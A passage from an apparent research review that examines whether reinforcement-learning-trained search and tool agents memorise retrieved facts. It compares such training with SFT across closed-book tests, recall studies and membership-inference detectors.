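| Neither | 54.4 | 1.92 | 31.2 | 2.40 |
| SFT stage only | 45.6 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.03 |

The table only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion, drawn from the second row, that the mechanism turns retrieved content into the model's own knowledge. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so a two-point difference is two or three answers. On MuSiQue, the version with neither component beat the version that lacked only the memorisation loss.

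A more serious problem is that the training questions came from two other datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A fact memorised in training would help here only if a test question needed it. The loss may instead have helped by giving the agent more practice at reasoning without documents. Testing agents trained with and without the loss on the training questions, with search switched off, would have shown how much the loss led the agent to memorise.

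The need for the extra loss doesn't show that plain reinforcement learning stores little, because the researchers didn't measure what it had stored before they added the loss. They argue that a model should memorise useful information as a person would, and that standard training relies on exploration and feedback instead, which explains what they expected.

Their training curves don't settle the question either. R1-Searcher, the earlier method without the memorisation loss, kept searching often throughout training. This would happen whether the model had stored nothing or had stored the answers but had no incentive to stop searching. With the new method, the number of searches rose for much of training, but the SFT stage had left the agent searching so little that it had a lot to gain from searching more.

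### Search agents answering from memory

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, asked a search agent to answer without searching. They tested the released 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model on seven question-answering datasets. The model searched on every question and gave exactly correct answers 39.4 per cent of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 27.6 per cent.

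Search-R1 was also tested with a prompt that offered no search engine, to count how many of its searches were unnecessary. In the reported breakdown, it answered 27.6 per cent of the questions correctly this way, the same share as the model trained without search. At face value, an agent that always searched could answer from memory as well as a model trained to do so.

Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point by chance, and Lin and colleagues don't comment on the match. They may have used one model's closed-book answers to label both rows. They also don't report the 7-billion-parameter model's score before training, so we couldn't calculate leakage from the 27.6 even if it were reliable.

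Their results for two smaller models do include scores from before training, but only for reinforcement learning without search. The table gives the percentage of closed-book answers that were exactly correct, averaged over the same seven datasets.

| Model | Untrained, asked only for the answer | Untrained, asked to reason first | After reinforcement learning without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 11.4 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
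| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |

Leakage can't explain the gains of 4.0 and 7.6 points between the last two columns, just as it can't for the model that Jin and colleagues trained without search. Part of the gains may come from better recall of facts the models already held, since changing the prompt alone raised Qwen's score by 7.7 points.

The first stage of Lin and colleagues' own method comes closer to isolating the effect of the search results. They trained one model on ten rollouts from memory and five with search for each question, and calculated GRPO advantages separately for the two groups. The model trained without search also had ten memory rollouts per question, so the main addition was the five search rollouts, in which the model could read and restate retrieved facts.

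Lin and colleagues report that, with search switched off, the model trained both ways only matched the model trained without search. It should have done better if training on those rollouts had stored many widely useful facts. This is some evidence that ordinary search training adds little to closed-book knowledge in general, but much weaker evidence about the particular facts returned in training, because the test questions were different.

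They came close to collecting the data for that too. To choose 8,192 training questions, they asked the untrained model each candidate question ten times without search, then selected equal numbers of easy and hard ones. After the first stage, they sampled closed-book answers to the training questions again, to teach the model when to search. They don't report a comparison of the two sets of answers, which would show how closed-book recall had changed on each question. The memory rollouts would cause some of any rise, but the model trained without search could serve as a baseline for that effect.

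They also trained agents with a penalty for each search in a correct rollout, which could in principle encourage a model to learn the answers. As they raised the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25, the average number of searches per question fell from 0.77 to 0.67, and overall accuracy fell from 33.2 to 32.1 per cent. When the agent did not search, it answered correctly 36.1 per cent of the time with the smallest penalty and 35.9 per cent with the largest. The higher penalty seems mainly to have made the agent search less often, with no clear sign that it knew more.

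### When the search returns nothing

In most search training, the model can choose whether to restate what it found. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, made restatement mandatory. Their method, CARL, trains models to use Wikipedia search and Python code. After each tool call, the model writes a short summary of the result. The software then replaces the raw result with the summary, so the summary has to contain any fact the model will need to copy later.

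Each summary also has its own advantage. A part of the network called the critic estimates $V$, the probability that the final answer will be correct, and the advantage is

$$A(\text{summary}) = V(\text{after the summary}) - V(\text{before the summary})$$

The estimate should rise when a summary keeps the founding year and fall when the year is lost. Kumar and colleagues checked this on 261 summaries, all of results that contained the fact the agent needed. The estimate rose for 139 of the 175 summaries that kept the fact and fell for 62 of the 86 that lost it.

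This rewards restating useful facts more directly than a single score for the whole episode does. But the raw result is still in the context while the agent writes the summary, so the agent can copy the year. Once it copies reliably, the critic should also predict a good summary in advance, so the advantage would be near zero. The agent also restated less incidental material as training went on. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average summary shrank from 198 to 84 tokens, and the share of tokens relevant to the answer rose from 48 to 79 per cent.

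The researchers then compared the CARL models with their untrained versions on standard tests, without tools. For perplexity, lower is better.

| Test without tools | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 74.2 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics (%) | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (%) | 58.7 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
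| WikiText-103, perplexity | 6.82 | 6.84 | 8.41 | 8.39 |

These results show that the training did little damage to the models' general abilities. They provide little evidence about leakage, because no test measured recall of facts that the search engine had returned. WikiText-103 is the closest, since it consists of Wikipedia articles. A model that had memorised much of Wikipedia during training should predict such articles better, and neither model's perplexity changed by more than 0.02. But a few thousand memorised names and dates would hardly affect an average over so much text.

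In another test, Kumar and colleagues made the agents call a tool and then replaced its output. They used 200 questions that the untrained model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tool output | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage about something else | 79.5 | 71.5 |
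| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

When the tool returns an empty result, the agent has to answer from memory, so the second row is close to a closed-book score. The 7-billion-parameter agent lost only 2.5 points, or five questions. But the researchers chose questions to fall within the untrained model's knowledge, so the agent could score well without any leakage. There is also no score for the untrained model under the same conditions. A more informative test would use questions from the training set that the untrained model could not answer.

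The CARL agent's tendency to skip searches has a similar explanation. On questions that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes answer, it used a tool 38.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent for a Search-R1 model that the researchers trained with PPO. The CARL agent received no bonus for skipping searches, and it was more accurate on these questions, at 87.0 per cent against 77.2. It had probably learned to rely more often on knowledge the untrained model already had.

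### A tool that supplies no new facts

Training with a tool can also greatly improve an agent's performance without it when the tool supplies no outside facts. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen models that answer questions about pictures and can use a tool to enlarge part of a picture. They tested the models at 21 points in training, with and without the tool.

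Let $a_{\text{tool}}(t)$ and $a_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the accuracy with and without the tool after $t$ steps of training, and let $G(t) = a_{\text{tool}}(t) - a_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the benefit of having it. The improvement with the tool splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{tool}}(t) - a_{\text{tool}}(0) = \big[a_{\text{free}}(t) - a_{\text{free}}(0)\big] + \big[G(t) - G(0)\big]$$

For example, suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent with the tool and from 50 to 65 per cent without it. Then 15 of the 20 points gained remain without the tool, and one could say that the model has internalised 75 per cent of its improvement. The other 5 points come from the tool's benefit growing from 10 to 15 points.

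Across six benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement was of the first kind. They also split the tool's net benefit into mistakes it corrected and correct answers it spoiled, and found that training mainly reduced the spoiled answers. The models made fewer errors after calling the tool, and the tool's description in the prompt interfered less with their answers. They made only limited progress at using the tool to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

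The gain without the tool must come mostly from better perception, better reasoning or a better grasp of the test format, rather than from storing the tool's contents in the weights. An enlarged picture contains only what was already in the original, and what it shows is usually true only of that picture. For example, reading the number on one house door in training doesn't tell the model the number on another.

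Results with image tools are therefore weak evidence about whether models memorise facts, but they are a useful warning about how to interpret search agents' scores. If a search agent kept 75 per cent of its improvement when tested without search, the cause might likewise be general skill rather than memorised facts. Control questions about facts that were not restated in any training episode would help separate the two explanations.

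The tool's description also matters in closed-book tests of search agents. If a closed-book prompt still describes the search engine, the agent may try to use it instead of answering. If the prompt omits the description, it will differ from the prompts used in training, which could lower the score even if the agent has stored the fact. Testing with both prompts would show how much the description affects the score.

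### The nearest comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning

None of these four studies trains models by both SFT and reinforcement learning on identical tool-using episodes and then tests closed-book recall of the facts the tools returned. Kumar and colleagues come closest, because they used both methods to train models from the same starting point for the same tasks. The table gives their 7-billion-parameter models' average percentage of correct answers on three search benchmarks, with search switched on.

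| Training | Correct with search (%) | Tested without tools |
|---|---|---|
| None, always using tools | 22.9 | yes |
| SFT on the model's own correct episodes | 25.1 | no |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 31.5 | no |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 35.5 | no |
| CARL | 42.2 | yes |

Testing the three middle rows without tools would already be informative, but a difference in closed-book recall could have several causes. The SFT model imitated its own writing, which contains few of the surprising phrases found in a stronger model's episodes. CARL requires summaries and deletes raw results, while Search-R1 leaves the results in the context. A model that searches better during training will also find the right answer more often, so it will have more correct facts to restate.

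Kumar and colleagues have already done much of the preparation for a better test. They asked the untrained model each training question five times without tools and recorded which ones it always failed. Among the evaluation questions, the 7-billion-parameter model always failed 76 per cent of those from HotpotQA and 57 per cent of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the rates are similar among the roughly 170,000 training questions, more than half would be suitable for measuring leakage.

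They would need to retest the untrained model on those questions alongside the trained models. If it answers a question correctly one time in ten, it has a 59 per cent chance of getting that question wrong on all five attempts, so some scores would rise on a second test without any training. They would also have to count how often each model restated each answer during training, as in the direct test outlined earlier.

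## Telling newly stored facts from better recall of old ones

A model's closed-book score can rise after reinforcement learning because the model gets better at recalling facts it had already stored. This probably explains part of the gains in the models that Jin et al. and Lin et al. trained without a search engine. Two groups have measured the effect by testing models only on facts that the training questions did not cover.

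### Better recall of facts outside the training questions

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, first compared released models on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1 per cent and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 77.8 per cent. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy of codes before answering, V3 scored 71.7 per cent and R1 scored 79.2 per cent, so V3 held much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

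Released models differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took 5,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. For each question, they counted how often the subject and the answer appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They treated a count of zero as a sign that the model had never seen the fact, and a count above 100 as a sign that it had seen it often. They then kept only the questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong on all three attempts.

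This left 731 rare facts for training and 208 common ones for testing. The two sets also covered different relations, so memorising training answers could hardly help on the test. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test asked about composers, parents, capitals, birthplaces and a few others.

GRPO on the rare facts raised the score on the common ones from 0 to 10.1 per cent, while SFT on the same questions raised it to 0.96 per cent. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 7.05 per cent after GRPO and 0.64 per cent after SFT. The researchers then changed one feature of the smaller model's training at a time.

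| Training on the same 731 questions | Correct (%) | Correct out of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on supplied answers | 0.96 | 2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40 | 5 |
| SFT on its own correct answers, sampled again for every batch | 9.62 | 20 |
| GRPO on rollouts sampled once | 3.37 | 7 |
| GRPO on rollouts sampled again for every pass | 7.69 | 16 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.1 | 21 |

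Fresh samples from the current model account for most of the gain, as they did for low forgetting. Learning from wrong answers added only one correct answer, well within the noise.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The baseline is zero only because the researchers chose questions the model had failed three times, so some scores would have risen on a retest without any training. SFT also trained the model to answer immediately, whereas GRPO let it reason first. The reward only required an acceptable answer to appear somewhere in the response, which favours responses that name several candidates. If the test used the same rule, some of the 21 successes could have come from longer lists of guesses.

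In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models give short answers without reasoning first, and a judge model gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. To keep memorised training answers out of the results, the researchers compared each test question with the ten most similar training questions, and dropped the test question if a judge model classified any of the ten as asking for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

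The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the remaining questions for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama, NQ | OLMo, NQ | Qwen, NQ | Llama, PopQA | OLMo, PopQA | Qwen, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| SFT on own correct answers | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
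| GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 22.3 |

GRPO gained 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions, far more than SFT. The two were close on PopQA, which is easy to miss because the researchers summarise SFT as offering limited improvement. Nothing helped much on SimpleQA, where the untrained models answered only about 4 to 5 per cent of questions correctly, so reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reinforce.

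Part of the gain may come from clearer answers. People marked 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. They accepted 56 and 64 of them, a gain of 8 points, while the judge model accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. The samples are small, but the judge wrongly rejected 11 answers from before training and only 5 from after it, so the scores in the table probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

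The researchers also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions that the untrained model got wrong, reinforcement learning corrected about 52 per cent of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those with none. With one or two samples per question, the trained models gave the right answer about as often as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. At 256 samples each, the gap between trained and untrained models had narrowed substantially. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly moves probability towards answers the model already held. The evidence for this is good, although some successes in 256 tries will be luck. A model that picks at random among 1,000 founding years has a 23 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in that many tries.

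On Natural Questions, SFT did nearly the reverse, quickly learning the training answers while its score on other questions hardly moved. In this closed-book setting, then, SFT stored the facts it trained on but did little to improve recall of other facts, whereas reinforcement learning did improve it.

Reinforcement learning may still have stored some of its training answers. The most helpful questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on these alone gave 83 per cent of the full gain, compared with 31 per cent for questions the model usually got right. The reward on these hardest questions also rose steadily during training. Yang and colleagues believe the model was recovering suppressed knowledge, but the reward would rise in the same way if the model guessed unknown answers by luck and training then reinforced those guesses.

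### Separating leakage from better recall

A test for leakage has to include the facts that the training episodes restated, so it can't simply drop them as Yang and colleagues did. It can subtract the gain on similar facts that were absent from training:

$$\text{net leakage} = \Delta_{\text{restated}} - \Delta_{\text{absent}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in closed-book recall from before training to after it. The subtraction could reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose recall of restated facts rose by 15 points after reinforcement learning and by 12 after SFT. Reinforcement learning would seem to leak more. But if recall of absent facts rose by as much as it did for Qwen on Natural Questions, which was 12.7 points for GRPO and 2.3 for SFT, net leakage would be about 2 points for reinforcement learning and 10 for SFT. (The general gain from tool training may well be smaller, because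 a model that always searches gets little practice at answering from memory.)

Subtracting the general improvement in recall can still overstate leakage when the facts are real. A model may have weakly remembered a company's founding year before training. Rewarding correct answers about that company can strengthen the old memory more than it improves recall in general, and the difference would count as leakage even if the model stored nothing from the tool in its weights.

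Invented facts, such as the made-up function names in *SE-BENCH*, avoid this problem because the model has nothing to recall. Researchers can also choose at random which invented facts go into training, so the included and excluded facts differ only by chance. Facts from after the model's training cutoff are nearly as good, but a model can sometimes infer or guess them.

Even a test with an invented fact can't fully separate storage from recall once the weights hold some trace of that fact. If both methods left the same weak association between Quillmere Optics and 1987, the model trained by reinforcement learning might state the year more often because it had become better at recalling weakly stored facts. Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate probability on the likeliest answers, which can change the log-probability of the correct year without adding any information about the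 company. Researchers could therefore also record where 1987 ranks among all possible years, since learning the year changes that ranking and concentrating probability does not.

### Recognising training examples

Researchers can also look for traces of training without asking the model any factual questions. Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Examples that were in it are members, and the rest are non-members. A detector gives each example a score $s$, and the usual measure of its quality is

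$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{member}) > s(\text{non-member})\big)$$

for a randomly chosen member and non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The simplest detector uses the model's loss on the example's text, since training on a text usually lowers its loss.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used this detector to compare SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems. They chose 128 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts. They put half of these, the members, into a training set of 640 problems and held out the rest. SFT trained the model on written reference solutions. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer and a small bonus for correct formatting. Both methods went through the members the same number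 of times.

| Model | AUC from the loss on the reference solution |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.491 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.493 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 |

This detector found an obvious trace of two passes of SFT but none of reinforcement learning. A second detector, which uses only the least likely tokens, gave nearly the same results. Reinforcement learning did change the model: accuracy on the training problems rose from 54.9 per cent in the first pass to 71.8 per cent in the second, and 59 of the 64 members contributed to at least one update.

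Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which depends on the final answer and not on the reference solution. The loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56 nats during reinforcement learning, almost equally for members and non-members, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

They also trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the next token of the reference solution from the model's internal state, and compared its success with that of the model's own output layer. The classifier's success indicates how much information about the token is present, and the output layer's indicates how much of it the model uses. In the later layers, SFT raised the classifier's score by 0.042 nats more for members than for non-members, and the output layer's by 0.182 nats more. For reinforcement learning, the differences were 0.002 and 0.028 nats.

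This comparison is more likely to detect a trace of SFT than of reinforcement learning, because SFT directly reduces the loss on the reference solution. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own rollouts, and the researchers did not measure the loss on those. The explanation also gives little reassurance about a fact that is itself the answer, such as Quillmere's founding year, because the reward depends on it.

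*Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward model trained on people's preferences. The model was much less likely to memorise examples used in the reward-modelling and reinforcement-learning stages than examples used for direct fine-tuning. But most of what it had memorised in an earlier fine-tuning stage stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

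### Traces that reinforcement learning does leave

After reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues' model did solve members more often than non-members, succeeding in 17.0 per cent of attempts at members and 8.8 per cent at non-members. Before training, the figures were 14.1 and 13.2 per cent. More of the new gap came from the fall on non-members than from the rise on members, and with 64 problems in each group, the interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points. Still, the result suggests that training on a question can change how a model answers it without making the reference text more likely.

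Other groups have used such changes in behaviour to detect which problems a model trained on. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of ways a model solves a problem, especially a problem it trained on. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, test for this narrowing by showing the model its own solution and telling it to find a different one. Their method, Self-Critique, compares the model's uncertainty at each token in the two solutions. If the two patterns are very similar, the model has probably reused an approach it learned in training.

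Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measure the narrowing from the text alone. They sample 32 solutions to a problem and, for each, find the share of the text that would have to be edited to turn it into the most similar other solution. They average the ten smallest of these distances, and a low score suggests that the problem was in the RLVR training data. The method works almost as well when the prompts are reworded, with an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.72.

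*LaRA*, by Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), uses the model's internal states instead. The researchers blank out key information in a question and measure how far the state at each layer moves, relative to similar questions. They also reword the blanked question and measure how much the state varies. For members (questions in the training data), the state tended to move further when information was missing and to vary less when only the wording changed.

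| Detector | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Tao and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 |
| Self-Critique | Tao and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.64 |
| Self-Critique | retest by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, eight models | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | the same eight models | 0.70 |
| LaRA | LIMR, a released mathematics model | 0.80 |
| LaRA with Self-Critique | Eurus, a released mathematics and coding model | 0.73 |

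These detectors do detect some signal, but less than the table suggests. In the retest, Self-Critique performed almost at chance, and on logic puzzles built to Tao and colleagues' own recipe its AUC was 0.43 to 0.54, where they had reported 0.63 to 0.67. Some of their other tests were very small. They put half of a 30-problem mathematics contest into training, so the AUC of 0.72 compares 15 problems that were in training with 15 that weren't. With samples that small, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.11.

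For released models, the members and non-members also come from different sources. Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from each model's training data with 30 from the 2026 AIME contest, so a detector could score well just because the contest problems are harder or differently worded. The retest shows that this can make a large difference. A detector based on ordinary perplexity averaged 0.67 on the four released models but only 0.53 on the four models trained on logic puzzles, where both groups of problems came from the same kind of source. The average for nearest-neighbour distance fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

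### Recognising a question without knowing the answer

Detecting that a question was used in training does not show that the model stored a fact. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model to answer every question about Quillmere Optics with the same search, the same sentence about the register and the same short reply. Its rollouts on a training question would be nearly identical, so nearest-neighbour distance would flag that question as part of the training set. With the register switched off, the model might still be unable to give the company's founding date.

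It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a fact the model has stored. A model that had stored the year might word the text around it differently each time, and a four-digit number hardly affects the distance between two long rollouts. Loss-based detectors have a similar weakness because they score whole solutions. An AUC of 0.908 after SFT could come from the solutions' phrasing and the order of their steps rather than from stored facts.

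The training data in these studies is almost entirely mathematics, logic puzzles and code, mostly without tools. A model can work out the answer to such a problem again each time, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact such as the founding year of an invented company. The lack of a loss-based trace after reinforcement learning on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning with a search engine stores no facts in the weights.

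Researchers could add membership inference to the direct test described earlier, using the log-probability of each company's correct founding year as the score. Suppose they invented 2,000 companies and chose 1,000 at random for tool training. If training stored none of the founding years in the weights, the expected AUC would be 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.013, so even an AUC of 0.54 would be hard to attribute to chance.
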